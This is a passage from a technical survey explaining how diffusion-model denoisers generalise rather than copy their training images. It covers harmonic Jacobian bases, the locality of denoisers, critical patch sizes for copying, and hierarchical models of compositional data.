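where the first term is lost signal and the second is noise that remains. The best factor is $\lambda_j = c_j^2/(c_j^2+\sigma^2)$. This is the formula for the linear denoiser again, with the squared coefficient of one particular image in place of the variance across the dataset. The error is then about $\sigma^2$ for a coefficient above the noise level and about $c_j^2$ for one below it.

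Now sort the coefficients by size and let $c_j^2$ fall as $j^{-(\alpha+1)}$. (This $\alpha$ describes single images and is not the exponent of the covariance spectrum.) The number of coefficients above the noise is $M \approx \sigma^{-2/(\alpha+1)}$. They contribute $M\sigma^2$ to the error, and the remaining ones add up to about $M^{-\alpha}$. Both amounts are of the same order:

$$\text{error} \approx M\sigma^2 + M^{-\alpha} \approx \sigma^{2\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

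The ambient dimension does not appear in the estimates of the error or the number of coefficients above the noise. At $\sigma = 0.01$, ignoring constants, $\alpha = 1$ gives about 100 such coefficients and an error of 0.01, while $\alpha = 4$ gives about six and an error of 0.0006. For comparison, the noise added to an 80 by 80 pixel image at this level has a squared length of 0.64.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues use this classical calculation to analyse trained networks. The calculation describes an "oracle" denoiser, because its factors depend on the clean image. David Donoho and Iain Johnstone showed in 1994 that a real denoiser can do nearly as well by comparing each noisy coefficient with a threshold.

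Choosing the basis is harder. The ideal basis would have the clean image as its first vector, leaving only one nonzero coefficient, but nobody can find that basis from the noisy image. If the candidate bases are built from a dictionary of vectors whose size grows only polynomially with $d$, picking the basis that best fits the noisy image gives the same exponent as the oracle.

Given a suitable dictionary, this method needs no training images. A network whose architecture already favours the right bases would therefore have much less to learn from data. This is how contours and smooth regions could help avoid an exponential sample size.

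### The basis inside a trained denoiser

To find out which basis a network uses, Kadkhodaie and colleagues compute its Jacobian $\nabla f(y)$, the matrix of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel. They removed all additive constants from their networks, which makes the output exactly $\nabla f(y)\,y$. The Jacobian is also approximately symmetric. Writing $e_j(y)$ for its eigenvectors and $\lambda_j(y)$ for its eigenvalues gives

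$$f(y) = \sum_j \lambda_j(y)\,\langle y, e_j(y)\rangle\, e_j(y).$$

So the network shrinks coefficients, as in the calculation above, but in a basis that depends on the noisy image. The ideal denoiser's Jacobian is $1/\sigma^2$ times the covariance of $x$ given $y$, the same matrix used to estimate intrinsic dimension. The ideal error is therefore $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the Jacobian's eigenvalues, averaged over noisy images, so a low error means that most eigenvalues are close to zero.

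Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined a U-Net trained on 100,000 faces by giving it an unseen face with noise of 0.15, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The eigenvectors were wave patterns that ran along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas. They call these patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. Higher-frequency patterns had smaller eigenvalues, and the coefficients of the clean face in this basis fell quickly.

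These patterns alone are not evidence of a bias in the network, since the ideal denoiser for faces might have the same eigenvectors. The team therefore trained networks on artificial images for which the best possible error is known from theory.

### Contour images and disks

In each contour image, a random smooth curve separates two random smooth backgrounds. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how smooth the curve and the backgrounds are, and is roughly the number of derivatives they have. It describes how smoothly brightness varies across one image, whereas $s$ in the minimax bounds measured the smoothness of a density over the space of all images.

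For these images, mathematicians had already found nearly optimal bases called bandlets, which are waves that bend to follow contours. In the best bandlet basis, the squared coefficients fall as $j^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and no denoiser can improve on the resulting error exponent. U-Nets trained on 100,000 contour images came close to this optimum for every $\alpha$ tested. Their eigenvectors were waves within the two regions and along the boundary, similar to bandlets but more flexible.

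The disk images vary in five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, and the brightness of the disk and of the background. At low noise, the ideal denoiser projects the noisy image onto the five directions in which the image can change, with an error of $5\sigma^2$. The five leading eigenvectors of the trained U-Net closely matched these directions. But the network also preserved noise along other directions, which had wave patterns on the background and around the edge of the disk. These extra directions grew in number as the noise fell, so the error decreased more slowly than $\sigma^2$.

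Two simpler datasets gave similar results.

| Training images | Best possible error at low noise | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Contours and smooth regions | order $\sigma^{2\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ | nearly the best exponent |
| Disks | $5\sigma^2$ | error falls too slowly |
| Sine waves of varying phase and strength | $2\sigma^2$ | extra wave patterns, error too high |
| One face at varying brightness | $\sigma^2$ | right exponent over most noise levels, error too high |

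The dataset in the last row contains only one face, made brighter or darker. Representing these images does not require wave patterns, yet the patterns appeared in the Jacobian after the face itself, so they must come from the network or its training. The disks also show that a lower intrinsic dimension does not always bring a network closer to the optimum. Disk images have only five dimensions, while contour images need more and more coefficients as the noise falls, but the network came closer to the best exponent on the contour images.

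The contour result is limited evidence of fidelity, because a nearly optimal exponent does not guarantee a small KL divergence. A network can have the best exponent while its error is, say, 10% above the minimum at every noise level. With this excess, the integral in the KL bound for the stochastic sampler grows like $\sigma^{-2/(\alpha+1)}$ as the lowest noise level falls, in proportion to the number of coefficients above the noise. The experiment also used a single dataset size, so it does not establish how many contour images the network needed.

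### Faces with shuffled pixels

Kadkhodaie and colleagues took 100,000 faces and shuffled the pixels of every image with the same random permutation. The results look like noise to a person, but the permutation loses no information. An ideal denoiser could put the pixels back in order, denoise the face and shuffle it again, with the same error as on the original faces.

The trained network's error was far higher than on ordinary faces and fell more slowly as the noise decreased. When the team put the pixels of the eigenvectors back in order, wave patterns that followed the facial features were still visible, but they were noisier and less precise. The network had evidently learned part of the hidden arrangement.

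Shuffling the pixels multiplies every image by the same permutation matrix $P$, which preserves all distances and so leaves the intrinsic dimension $k$ unchanged. The covariance matrix becomes $P\Sigma P^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues as $\Sigma$. The density is as smooth as before, and the exact minimiser $\hat f$ collapses onto a training image at the same noise level. *Generalised Diffusion Probabilistic Scale-Spaces* (2023) proves that the noise also has the same distribution for every pixel order. So neither low intrinsic dimension nor a steep spectrum can fully explain why a convolutional network learns faces well.

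The same argument applies to sparsity. If a face has few large coefficients in the basis $e_j$, its shuffled version has the same coefficients in the basis $Pe_j$. Shuffling destroys the match between the basis in which the image is sparse and the bases the network is biased towards.

The test reports denoising errors for only one dataset size, so those errors could reflect a lasting bias, too few samples or too little training.

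English, Kirchler and Lippert (2023), in *MixerFlow*, ran a similar test on normalising flows, generative models that can compute the probability density of any image. They measured the average negative log-density of real images, which equals the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence from the data to the model. Shuffling leaves the entropy unchanged, so any increase in this average comes from the KL divergence. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 in bits per dimension.

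| Model | Original images | Patches reordered, pixels shuffled within patches | All pixels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow (convolutional) | 3.51 | 4.06 | 5.18 |
| MixerFlow (fully connected layers on patches) | 3.46 | 3.49 | 4.09 |

Shuffling all the pixels in 3,072-dimensional images raised Glow's KL divergence by about 5,100 bits per image, even though the Glow model for shuffled images had four times as many parameters. It raised MixerFlow's by about 1,900 bits. MixerFlow relies much less than Glow on the order of pixels within a patch or of patches within the image, which explains why the milder shuffle hardly affected it.

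### Could another architecture handle the shuffle?

How hard shuffled faces are to learn depends on the network. A U-Net with an extra layer that reverses the permutation would do as well on them as an ordinary U-Net does on unshuffled faces. But somebody would have to know the permutation to build that layer, or the network would have to learn it from the data.

A fully connected network has no built-in pixel order, so it gains nothing from the natural one. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019), such a network classified handwritten digits as accurately with shuffled pixels as with ordinary ones, while a convolutional network lost accuracy on the shuffled images and became less accurate than the fully connected one.

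Many recent image models use transformers, which divide the image into tokens, usually small square patches. Attention layers let every token draw on every other, and each token carries a code for its position. *Perceiver* (2021) points out that a network can still recover the spatial layout from these codes if the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way. But dividing the image into patches makes pixel order matter again. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) found that swapping pixels before cutting the patches badly damaged a transformer's performance on ImageNet. Both results concern image recognition, so the direct test would be to train a diffusion transformer with one token per pixel on the shuffled faces.

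*On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared diffusion transformers of this kind with U-Nets that use the same amount of compute, on ordinary images of 32 by 32 pixels. The Jacobian eigenvectors of the U-Net were again harmonic, but those of the transformer were irregular, sparse patterns. Yet with 1,000 or 10,000 training images, the transformer had a smaller gap between training and test error than the U-Net. With 100,000 images, the gap was small for both. A diffusion model therefore does not need harmonic eigenvectors to generalise, in the sense of having similar error on training and test images.

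*On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization in Diffusion Transformers*, the later version of the work, more cautiously states that this kind of analysis can't reveal a transformer's biases because of its nonlinear operations. The Jacobian still describes how a transformer responds to small changes in its input, but the output no longer equals $\nabla f(y)\,y$, so the Jacobian's eigenvectors need not form the basis in which the network removes noise.

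An and colleagues found a different regularity in the attention layers. As the training set grew from 10 to 100,000 images, each token attended more to its near neighbours. The team then restricted attention in the first six of the twelve layers to nearby pixels. This improved the smaller transformer's FID from 9.7 to 8.5 with 10,000 faces, but made little difference with 100,000. Restricting the last six layers instead worsened the FID with 10,000 faces to 18.1. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) also report that a variety of architectures share a bias towards local operations.

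A related property, sparse connectivity, may make memorisation harder in both convolutional networks and transformers, where each unit receives input from only a few coordinates. *What Architectural Inductive Bias Makes Diffusion Models Succeed?* proves that memorisation is strictly harder with such sparse connections than in fully connected networks, because gradient descent then depends on the geometry of small patches rather than whole images.

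### Preferences before training

Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, looked for biases in untrained networks. They averaged the products of pairs of output pixels over a million randomly initialised networks and computed the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. For U-Nets, the eigenvectors were wave patterns that adapted to the shape of an image when the input was a noisy version of it. The harmonic patterns therefore seem to come from the architecture. Transformers produced no wave patterns, and many of their eigenvalues were equal, which Floros and colleagues interpret as a weaker bias.

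They also trained U-Nets on datasets of 16 by 16 pixels that varied along a single direction. All these datasets have $k = 1$ and the same covariance spectrum, yet the error depended on the direction and was highest for low-frequency patterns. Similarly, transformers learned a sphere consistently better in one three-dimensional subspace than in another.

One result from Floros and colleagues seems to conflict with the shuffled faces. They rotated the pixel space of three image datasets so that the directions of greatest variance matched those easiest for the U-Net. This also scrambles contours, but it brought the generated distribution closer to the true one in a version of the Wasserstein distance. The results may conflict because the measures differ. This distance mostly reflects the few directions with high variance, while removing faint noise depends on fine detail. Floros and colleagues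 do not expect the distance to track visual quality, and their networks were small.

Jacobians can also help compare large transformers. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) studies three ImageNet models that work on compressed images. The better generators had larger leading eigenvalues, although denoising error did not distinguish the models. This is compatible with the rule that a good denoiser has a small sum of eigenvalues, because a network can respond strongly along a few relevant directions and weakly along all the others. When Graikos and colleagues changed the training loss to encourage either property, image quality improved, and encouraging both improved it further.

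### A class of bases without a definition

Kadkhodaie and colleagues recognise geometry-adaptive harmonic bases by their appearance and don't formally define them. They suggest that the waves in these bases come from convolutions, whose eigenvectors are sine waves, and that the adaptation to edges comes from the interaction between convolutions and the network's nonlinear steps. Bandlets are formally defined, but the networks' bases are more varied. Floros and colleagues also call a precise definition an open question.

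The exponential requirement for the bump densities came from counting the candidates. Nobody can yet count the denoisers that a U-Net favours, or show that their bases come from a dictionary small enough for the classical result to apply. The theory therefore can't predict whether learning faces should take a thousand images, 100,000 or ten million.

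## Pixels that depend mainly on their neighbours

Many of the denoisers that a U-Net favours are local, a property simple enough to analyse exactly. A denoiser is local if its estimate of each pixel depends only on a patch of noisy pixels around it. The exact minimiser $\hat f$ is not local because its weights depend on distances between whole images, so a change in one corner of the noisy image can alter every pixel of the output.

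Trained networks are approximately local. Niedoba and colleagues took a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly an output pixel responds to small changes in each input pixel. At $\sigma = 30$, a 13 by 13 pixel square around the output pixel accounted for half of the total response. At $\sigma = 0.03$, a 3 by 3 square was enough.

The patch shrinks because distant pixels become less useful as the noise falls. Averaging $m$ similar pixels reduces the noise from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt m$ but blurs the image. The blur is worth accepting when the noise is high, but when the noise is low, the pixel is already close to its true value and only its immediate neighbours can improve the estimate.

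### Densities built from small groups of pixels

A patch of 3 by 3 greyscale pixels has nine dimensions, whereas the whole image may have 6400. If the distribution of images follows from the distributions of such patches, learning it should take far fewer samples. Statisticians express this idea with densities that factorise,

$$p(x) = \prod_I g_I(x_I),$$

where each factor $g_I$ depends only on a small group $I$ of pixels. Markov random fields, a traditional model of images, have this form. In such a field, a pixel's neighbours contain all the information that the rest of the image provides about it.

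Suppose that the largest group has $m$ pixels and that every factor has smoothness $s$. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Estimation of a Factorizable Density using Diffusion Models*, prove that a diffusion model then reaches a total variation error of about

$$n^{-s/(m+2s)},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and that no method has a better rate. This is the earlier minimax rate with the group size $m$ in place of $d$. The data may fill all $d$ dimensions, so the result does not rely on a low intrinsic dimension. Training also does not need to know which pixels form the groups. The proof uses sparse networks that share weights, as convolutional networks do, but Kwon and colleagues note that Fan and colleagues obtained the same rate in 2025 with fully connected ones.

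For $m = 9$, $s = 2$ and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about three million samples instead of $10^{3202}$, but it holds $d$ fixed and ignores constants, which can be large. Suppose a 6400-pixel image consists of about 711 independent blocks of nine pixels. The total error is about $\sqrt{711}$ times the error in each block, so keeping the total at 0.1 requires an error of about 0.004 per block. That raises the requirement to about $6 \times 10^{15}$ images. If all the blocks have the same distribution, a network that shares weights can learn from all of them at once, which reduces the requirement to about $8 \times 10^{12}$ images. This requirement grows as a power of the image size rather than exponentially, but it is still far above $10^5$.

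A density that factorises over small groups of pixels does not always have a local denoiser. Suppose neighbouring pixels nearly always have the same brightness, so every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white. Factors for pairs of neighbours can describe this density, but under heavy noise the best way to tell black from white is to average the whole image. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) uses the idea of phases from physics to study when local denoisers are good enough.

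### The best denoiser that sees only a patch

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out what training would produce if the denoiser had to be local but could otherwise be any function. The squared error is a sum over pixels, so the calculation that gave $\hat f$ works for each pixel separately. Write $P_j$ for the patch around pixel $j$. The best local estimate of that pixel is

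$$\hat f_j(y) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_{ij}(y)\, x_{i,j}, \qquad w_{ij}(y) \propto \exp\!\big(-\|y_{P_j} - x_{i,P_j}\|^2/2\sigma^2\big),$$

with weights that sum to one over the training images $i$. It is the old formula, except that it compares patches and not whole images. Different parts of the output can therefore draw on different training images.

Convolutional networks also apply the same weights at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, a property called translation equivariance. On its own, this property would add little, because the best equivariant denoiser generates only shifted copies of the training images. Combined with locality, it lets the denoiser use training patches from every position when denoising a patch in one position.

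Kamb and Ganguli prove that, when the sampler converges, the output is a mosaic of training patches. Each pixel equals the centre of the training patch closest to the generated patch around it. In their simplest example, the training set has two images, one all black and one all white, and the patches are 3 by 3. Every output pixel must then have the majority colour of its patch. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule. In an 80 by 80 image whose top and bottom edges are joined, such stripes alone allow about $5 \times 10^{16}$ different outputs.

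The example also shows that a model's new outputs can be unfaithful to the true distribution. If that distribution contains only all-black and all-white images, every striped output is wrong, and a model that copied its two training images would be exactly right. Locality helps only to the extent that distant parts of the data can vary independently.

The approximation is fairly good for photographs. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks, then compared the outputs pixel by pixel. They measured agreement by $r^2$, the share of the variation in pixel values that the formula accounts for, and the median was about 0.9 or higher on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and small faces. The formula needs no training, but they set its patch size at each noise level to match the networks.

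The networks differed in their use of position. On faces, a U-Net's output seemed to depend on where each pixel was, so the formula worked better when it compared only patches from the same position. A plainer convolutional network, in which each output pixel could depend on at most 17 by 17 input pixels, did not seem to use position, and its faces were less orderly. Networks usually pad the image with zeros at the edges, which provides some information about position near the edges. When Kamb and Ganguli removed this cue by joining opposite edges, networks trained on digits produced images closer to texture.

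### Why a local denoiser can have a low training loss

Niedoba and colleagues found that trained networks have a much higher training loss than $\hat f$ only at intermediate noise, though we might expect this at all noise levels if the networks are local and $\hat f$ is not. They compared four networks trained on CIFAR-10, including two transformers, with $\hat f$ on noisy training images. All four were close to $\hat f$ at low and high noise. Between about $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 10$, they differed from it substantially, and in similar ways.

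A local denoiser loses little at very low and very high noise. When a training image has very little noise, even a small patch is enough to identify it, so the local formula and $\hat f$ return the same result. At very high noise, both return roughly the average of the dataset.

During generation, though, the noisy image need not come from any training image. Its patches can resemble patches from many different ones, and then the local formula and $\hat f$ disagree even at low noise. On images that the sampler had reached, Niedoba and colleagues found that patch denoisers matched the network better than $\hat f$ did at every noise level below 3. They combined overlapping patches into a complete denoiser that needs no training, and its samples shared much of the structure of the network's. (*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) treats this denoiser as one case of a more general formula.)

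### Is locality in the network or in the data?

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that locality comes from the images rather than the network's architecture, even though convolutions combine nearby pixels. Their main evidence is that the best linear denoiser is about as local as a trained network, despite having no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

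Each row of the matrix that this denoiser applies, $\Sigma(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$, contains the weights of all the noisy pixels in the estimate of one clean pixel. In ordinary photographs, the correlation between pixels weakens with distance, so the large weights lie close to the pixel being estimated. On specialised datasets, the weights instead resemble principal components. Lukoianov and colleagues used these patterns to build a denoiser that matched a trained network better than earlier formulas with hand-designed patches did.

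An and colleagues found that attention in transformers becomes more local as the training set grows, which also suggests that the locality comes from the data. But the architecture still matters, because convolutional networks do much worse on faces when the pixels are shuffled, while the best linear denoiser does not.

Correlations in the data cannot be the whole cause either, since $\hat f$ is computed from the same images and is not local. The correlations determine which pixels are useful for denoising. Something else, such as the linear form of the denoiser or a limit on training, has to stop the model from using the remaining pixels to identify a training image.

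### How much information it takes to copy

Hunt and colleagues asked how large a patch can be before a local denoiser begins to copy. Their theory covers any model that computes each pixel from a restricted observation $c$ of the noisy image, such as a patch, a blurred version of the image, or a few of its principal components. The model weights each training image by the probability that it produced $c$, then returns the weighted average of their values at that pixel. It copies at that pixel if one training image receives nearly all the weight.

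The answer depends on the mutual information $I(x; c)$, which is the average amount by which the observation reduces uncertainty about the clean image $x$. Singling out one of $n$ equally likely images takes $\ln n$ nats. Copying therefore requires

$$I(x; c) \ge \ln n.$$

Fano's inequality, a standard result, makes this half of the argument rigorous, but it does not rule out that a model might avoid copying even when the information $I$ exceeds $\ln n$. To settle this, Hunt and colleagues calculated the entropy of the weights, which measures how widely the weights are spread over the training images. The entropy equals $\ln n - I$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. The observation therefore leaves about $n e^{-I}$ training images plausible, and copying starts when this number falls to one.

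The calculation uses the same physics of glasses as Biroli and colleagues, and it confirms their conjecture about when the unrestricted minimiser collapses. It applies in the limit of large $\ln n$ and assumes that the information varies little from one observation to another. Hunt and colleagues checked it on 5 by 5 patches from CIFAR-10 and CelebA, with $n$ from 256 to 16,384. The mutual information of real photographs is unknown, so they used the value for a Gaussian with the same covariance, which is at least as high as the true value. The measured entropies followed the prediction closely.

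### The critical patch size

For independent Gaussian pixels with variance 1, copying from a patch $\ell$ pixels wide begins under the same condition as collapse for whole images, with $\ell^2$ in place of $d$:

$$\frac{\ell^2}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right) = \ln n.$$

Solving for $\ell$ gives the critical patch size,

$$\ell_c = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{\ln(1+1/\sigma^2)}} \;\approx\; \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n} \quad \text{for large } \sigma.$$

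The patch has to shrink as the noise falls, because each pixel then reveals more.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Critical width, $n = 10^5$ | Critical width, $n = 10^7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 57 |
| 3 | 15 | 17 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

A hundred times more data makes the patch less than a fifth wider. In photographs, neighbouring pixels share some information, so the critical patches are larger than those in the table. Hunt and colleagues prove that these patches still grow in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\ln n}$ at high noise if the statistics are the same everywhere in the image and every additional pixel adds some new information.

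The best patch size is usually just below the critical size, where the denoiser uses as much information as it can without copying. In one test at $\sigma = 1$, patches 7 pixels wide gave the best results on an unseen image. Patches 5 pixels wide gave poor results on both seen and unseen images. Patches 15 pixels wide restored a training image perfectly but did badly on the unseen one.

### The patch size that denoising needs

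Avoiding copies would be no use if the patches were too small to remove the noise. To estimate the necessary size, Hunt and colleagues consider the power spectrum of images, meaning the variance of waves of each spatial frequency $f$. In photographs it falls roughly as

$$f^{-(2-\varepsilon)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. (Here $\varepsilon$ is not an error. The paper's introduction writes the exponent with the opposite sign, but the derivation uses this one.) The number of waves with frequency up to $f$ grows as $f^2$, so this corresponds to a covariance spectrum with $\alpha$ slightly below 1.

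If $\varepsilon$ were zero, images would be scale-invariant. Every doubling of frequency would contain the same total variance, and enlarging or shrinking an image would not change these statistics.

White noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every frequency, so the finest waves that the best linear denoiser keeps have a frequency at which $f^{-(2-\varepsilon)}$ is proportional to $\sigma^2$. To estimate a pixel, the denoiser averages over a region about as wide as one of these waves, which gives

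$$\ell_{\text{need}} \propto \sigma^{2/(2-\varepsilon)}.$$

For scale-invariant images, the patch that denoising needs and the patch at which copying starts both grow in proportion to $\sigma$. If a dataset is large enough for small images, it is then large enough for images of any size. For $\varepsilon$ above zero, the necessary patch grows slightly faster than the critical one, and the dataset has to make up the difference:

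$$\sigma\sqrt{\ln n} \gtrsim \sigma^{2/(2-\varepsilon)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln n \gtrsim \sigma^{2\varepsilon/(2-\varepsilon)} \propto \ell_{\text{need}}^{\,\varepsilon}.$$

No patch has to be wider than the image. For images $L$ pixels wide, $\ln n$ therefore needs to grow only as $L^\varepsilon$.

If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $10^4$ images are enough at a width of 64 pixels, then at a width of 1024, $\ln n$ has to be $16^{0.2} \approx 1.74$ times as large. This gives $n \approx 10^{6.96}$, or about nine million images. The larger images have 256 times as many pixels, so if $\ln n$ grew in proportion to the number of pixels, $10^{1024}$ images would be needed.

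The answer is sensitive to $\varepsilon$. The same calculation gives about 190,000 images with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 1.5 billion with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The starting figure of $10^4$ is also an assumption, because the theory gives the rate of growth but not the constant.

The critical and necessary patch sizes measured on small greyscale faces, CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits stayed close together as the noise changed. Hunt and colleagues saw little sign of the gap that a positive $\varepsilon$ should produce, though they expect it to matter more for very large images. Preliminary face results from Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest even slower growth, because the number of extra images fell at the last doubling of the width, whereas the formula with a positive $\varepsilon$ predicts a rise.

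### Trained networks early and late in training

Hunt and colleagues trained diffusion transformers and U-Nets with attention layers on sets of 10,000 images, then compared their outputs with those of local models. They chose the local models' patch sizes by denoising error on held-out images, without reference to the networks, so the comparison is a stricter test than Kamb and Ganguli's.

| Training images | Transformer, median $r^2$ at 30 and 400 epochs | U-Net, median $r^2$ at 30 and 400 epochs |
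|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces, 64 by 64 | 0.91, 0.87 | 0.89, 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91, 0.88 | 0.90, 0.87 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.90, 0.81 | 0.85, 0.80 |
| Clothing | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.92 |

Agreement generally peaked after 10 to 30 epochs and then declined slowly. Around the peak, networks trained on disjoint sets of images turned the same noise into nearly the same picture, and so did the local models built from those sets. Locality can therefore produce, without training, the kind of agreement that Kadkhodaie and colleagues observed.

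The high $r^2$ values overstate the match because broad areas of light and dark account for much of the variation in pixel values, and even a Gaussian model predicts those areas fairly well. Hunt and colleagues say the outputs visibly change more during later training than the small drop in $r^2$ suggests.

### What patches leave out

The growth of $\ln n$ as $L^\varepsilon$ concerns avoiding copies with patches large enough for linear denoising. It does not bound the distance between the generated distribution and the true one. Pixels in photographs depend on each other over longer distances than their correlations show, and a denoiser that uses these dependencies needs larger patches. Hunt and colleagues point out that Lukoianov and colleagues' method of choosing patches from the linear denoiser fails on handwritten digits, which are far from Gaussian.

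A rough calculation shows how far apart a local model can coordinate details. A feature $w$ pixels wide that differs from its surroundings by one standard deviation starts to stand out when $\sigma$ falls to about $w$, because averaging its $w^2$ pixels divides the noise by $w$. For independent pixels and $n = 10^5$ images, the critical patch is then about $4.8w$ wide, so it extends only $2.4w$ to either side of its centre. That is enough to coordinate a finger with its neighbour but not a whole hand. Ten billion images would increase the distance to only $3.4w$. Correlated pixels allow larger patches, and influence can spread from patch to patch over several sampling steps, but the patches shrink as sampling proceeds.

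Kamb and Ganguli observed such errors in networks trained on pictures of clothing, which generated trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. The local formula often produced the same mistakes from the same noise. Late in sampling, the patches were less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture could turn into a sleeve without information about how many sleeves there already were.

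Attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, reduce the match with the local formula. For a U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the local formula matched the network's outputs with a median $r^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact minimiser. In many cases the network seemed to turn the local model's mosaic into a recognisable object against a smoother background.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the account based on locality and equivariance to discrete diffusion models that corrupt data by replacing symbols at random. For models that mask symbols, it finds that these two properties are not enough to determine how the model generalises, and it adds assumptions about the architecture and training.

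By 300 epochs, Hunt and colleagues' image networks were producing coherent pictures instead of mosaics. Networks trained on different sets of 10,000 images still produced similar pictures, so the coherence did not come from copying training images. The networks had learned long-range structure that does not fit in a patch of the critical size.

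## Data built from parts within parts

Distant parts of a picture can fit together because they belong to the same larger object. In a picture of trousers, for example, the position of one leg largely determines the position of the other. Linguists and vision researchers have long described data as wholes made of parts, which are made of smaller parts, and so on down to words or pixels. In such a hierarchy, a short chain connects any two pixels, going up from one to the object and down to the other. A network that can infer the object therefore doesn't need a separate rule for every pair of distant patches.

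### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) studies a model of such data that is simple enough to analyse. The model has $L$ levels of hidden symbols above a visible string, and each level has its own alphabet of $v$ symbols. A random top symbol expands into $s$ symbols on the level below, and each of these expands into $s$ more. After $L$ rounds, this produces a visible string of length $d = s^L$.

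Each hidden symbol has $m$ equally likely expansions, which are interchangeable, like synonyms. A random draw fixes these rules before sampling starts, and no two symbols share an expansion. Anyone who knows the rules can therefore work back from a string to the hidden symbols above it.

Take $v = 16$, $m = 4$, $s = 2$ and $L = 4$, so that $d = 16$. (The artificial grammar in the experiments on early stopping was the same model with three levels.) Producing a string takes $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$ choices among four expansions, so a single top symbol generates

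$$m^{(d-1)/(s-1)} = 4^{15} \approx 1.07 \text{ billion}$$

different strings. The 16 top symbols together generate about 17 billion, which is still only one in a billion of all possible strings of this length.

A purely local model does badly on such data. If it has learned only which pairs of visible symbols are valid, all eight pairs in each output will be valid, but only one output in 16,384 will also obey the higher-level rules.

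The ratio $f = m/v^{s-1}$ is the share of all groups of $s$ symbols that are valid, here a quarter. The rules restrict the data only if $f$ is below 1, because at $f = 1$ every string is valid and there are no rules to learn.

### Finding the hidden symbols from context

The training data contain only the visible strings, so a network has to discover the hidden symbols. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, argue that it does so by comparing contexts. The rest of a string depends on a hidden symbol but not on which of its $m$ expansions appears. All $m$ expansions therefore occur in the same contexts equally often, so a network can group them. The program word2vec learned relations between words in a similar way, by predicting each word's neighbours.

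Once the network treats all expansions of a hidden symbol as equivalent, it can replace each group of $s$ visible symbols with the hidden symbol above it. This shortens the string by a factor of $s$, and the same procedure works on the next level. Denoising also becomes simpler. In the small case, restoring the first symbol from the other 15 requires only four pieces of information: the symbol next to it, and the hidden symbols above the next two symbols, the following four and the last eight.

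The number of samples follows from how strong these context effects are. The relevant quantity is the correlation between one visible symbol and a group of $s$ symbols elsewhere in the string. For large $v$ and $m$, and up to a factor that depends on $f$, rules at level $\ell \geq 2$ create correlations of typical size

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{v^3 m^{\ell+2}}}, \qquad \text{against sampling noise of} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{v^2 m\, n}}.$$

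Each extra level divides the squared correlation by $m$, because the choice among $m$ expansions partly hides the symbol above. The correlation exceeds the noise once $n$ is larger than about $v m^{\ell+1}$. The lowest level is easier to learn, since the training data only has to include each of the $vm$ valid groups.

| Level of the rules | Visible symbols they connect | Samples needed | For $v = 16$, $m = 4$ |
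|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $vm$ | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | $vm^3$ | 1,024 |
| 3 | 8 | $vm^4$ | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | $vm^5$ | 16,384 |

Learning all the rules takes about $v m^{L+1}$ samples. Since $d = s^L$, the factor $m^L$ equals $d^{\log m/\log s}$, so the number of samples needed grows as a power of $d$, not exponentially. In the small case, $m^L$ is 256, or $d^2$, and the 16,384 samples are about one in a million of the valid strings. Doubling the length to 32 multiplies the number of samples needed by four, while the number of valid strings rises from 17 billion to about $7 \times 10^{19}$.

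Favero and colleagues tested this on discrete diffusion models that corrupt strings by replacing symbols at random. They stopped training before the models could memorise. As $n$ grew, the generated strings obeyed the lowest rules first and then those at higher levels. With $L = 2$, the number of samples needed for half of the outputs to obey the top rule grew roughly as $m^3$, as predicted. The number needed by a simple clustering algorithm that used only the correlations scaled the same way.

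The derivation assumes that the network learns a rule as soon as there are enough data to detect the corresponding correlation, so it isn't a proof for U-Nets. A calculation with a single step of gradient descent supports this assumption only for the lowest hidden level. The U-Net in the experiments had one block per level and filters exactly $s$ symbols wide, so its layout already matched the tree. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) proves that repeated clustering by context recovers the hidden symbols. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that deep convolutional networks can learn the model from labelled strings, which is an easier setting than generation.

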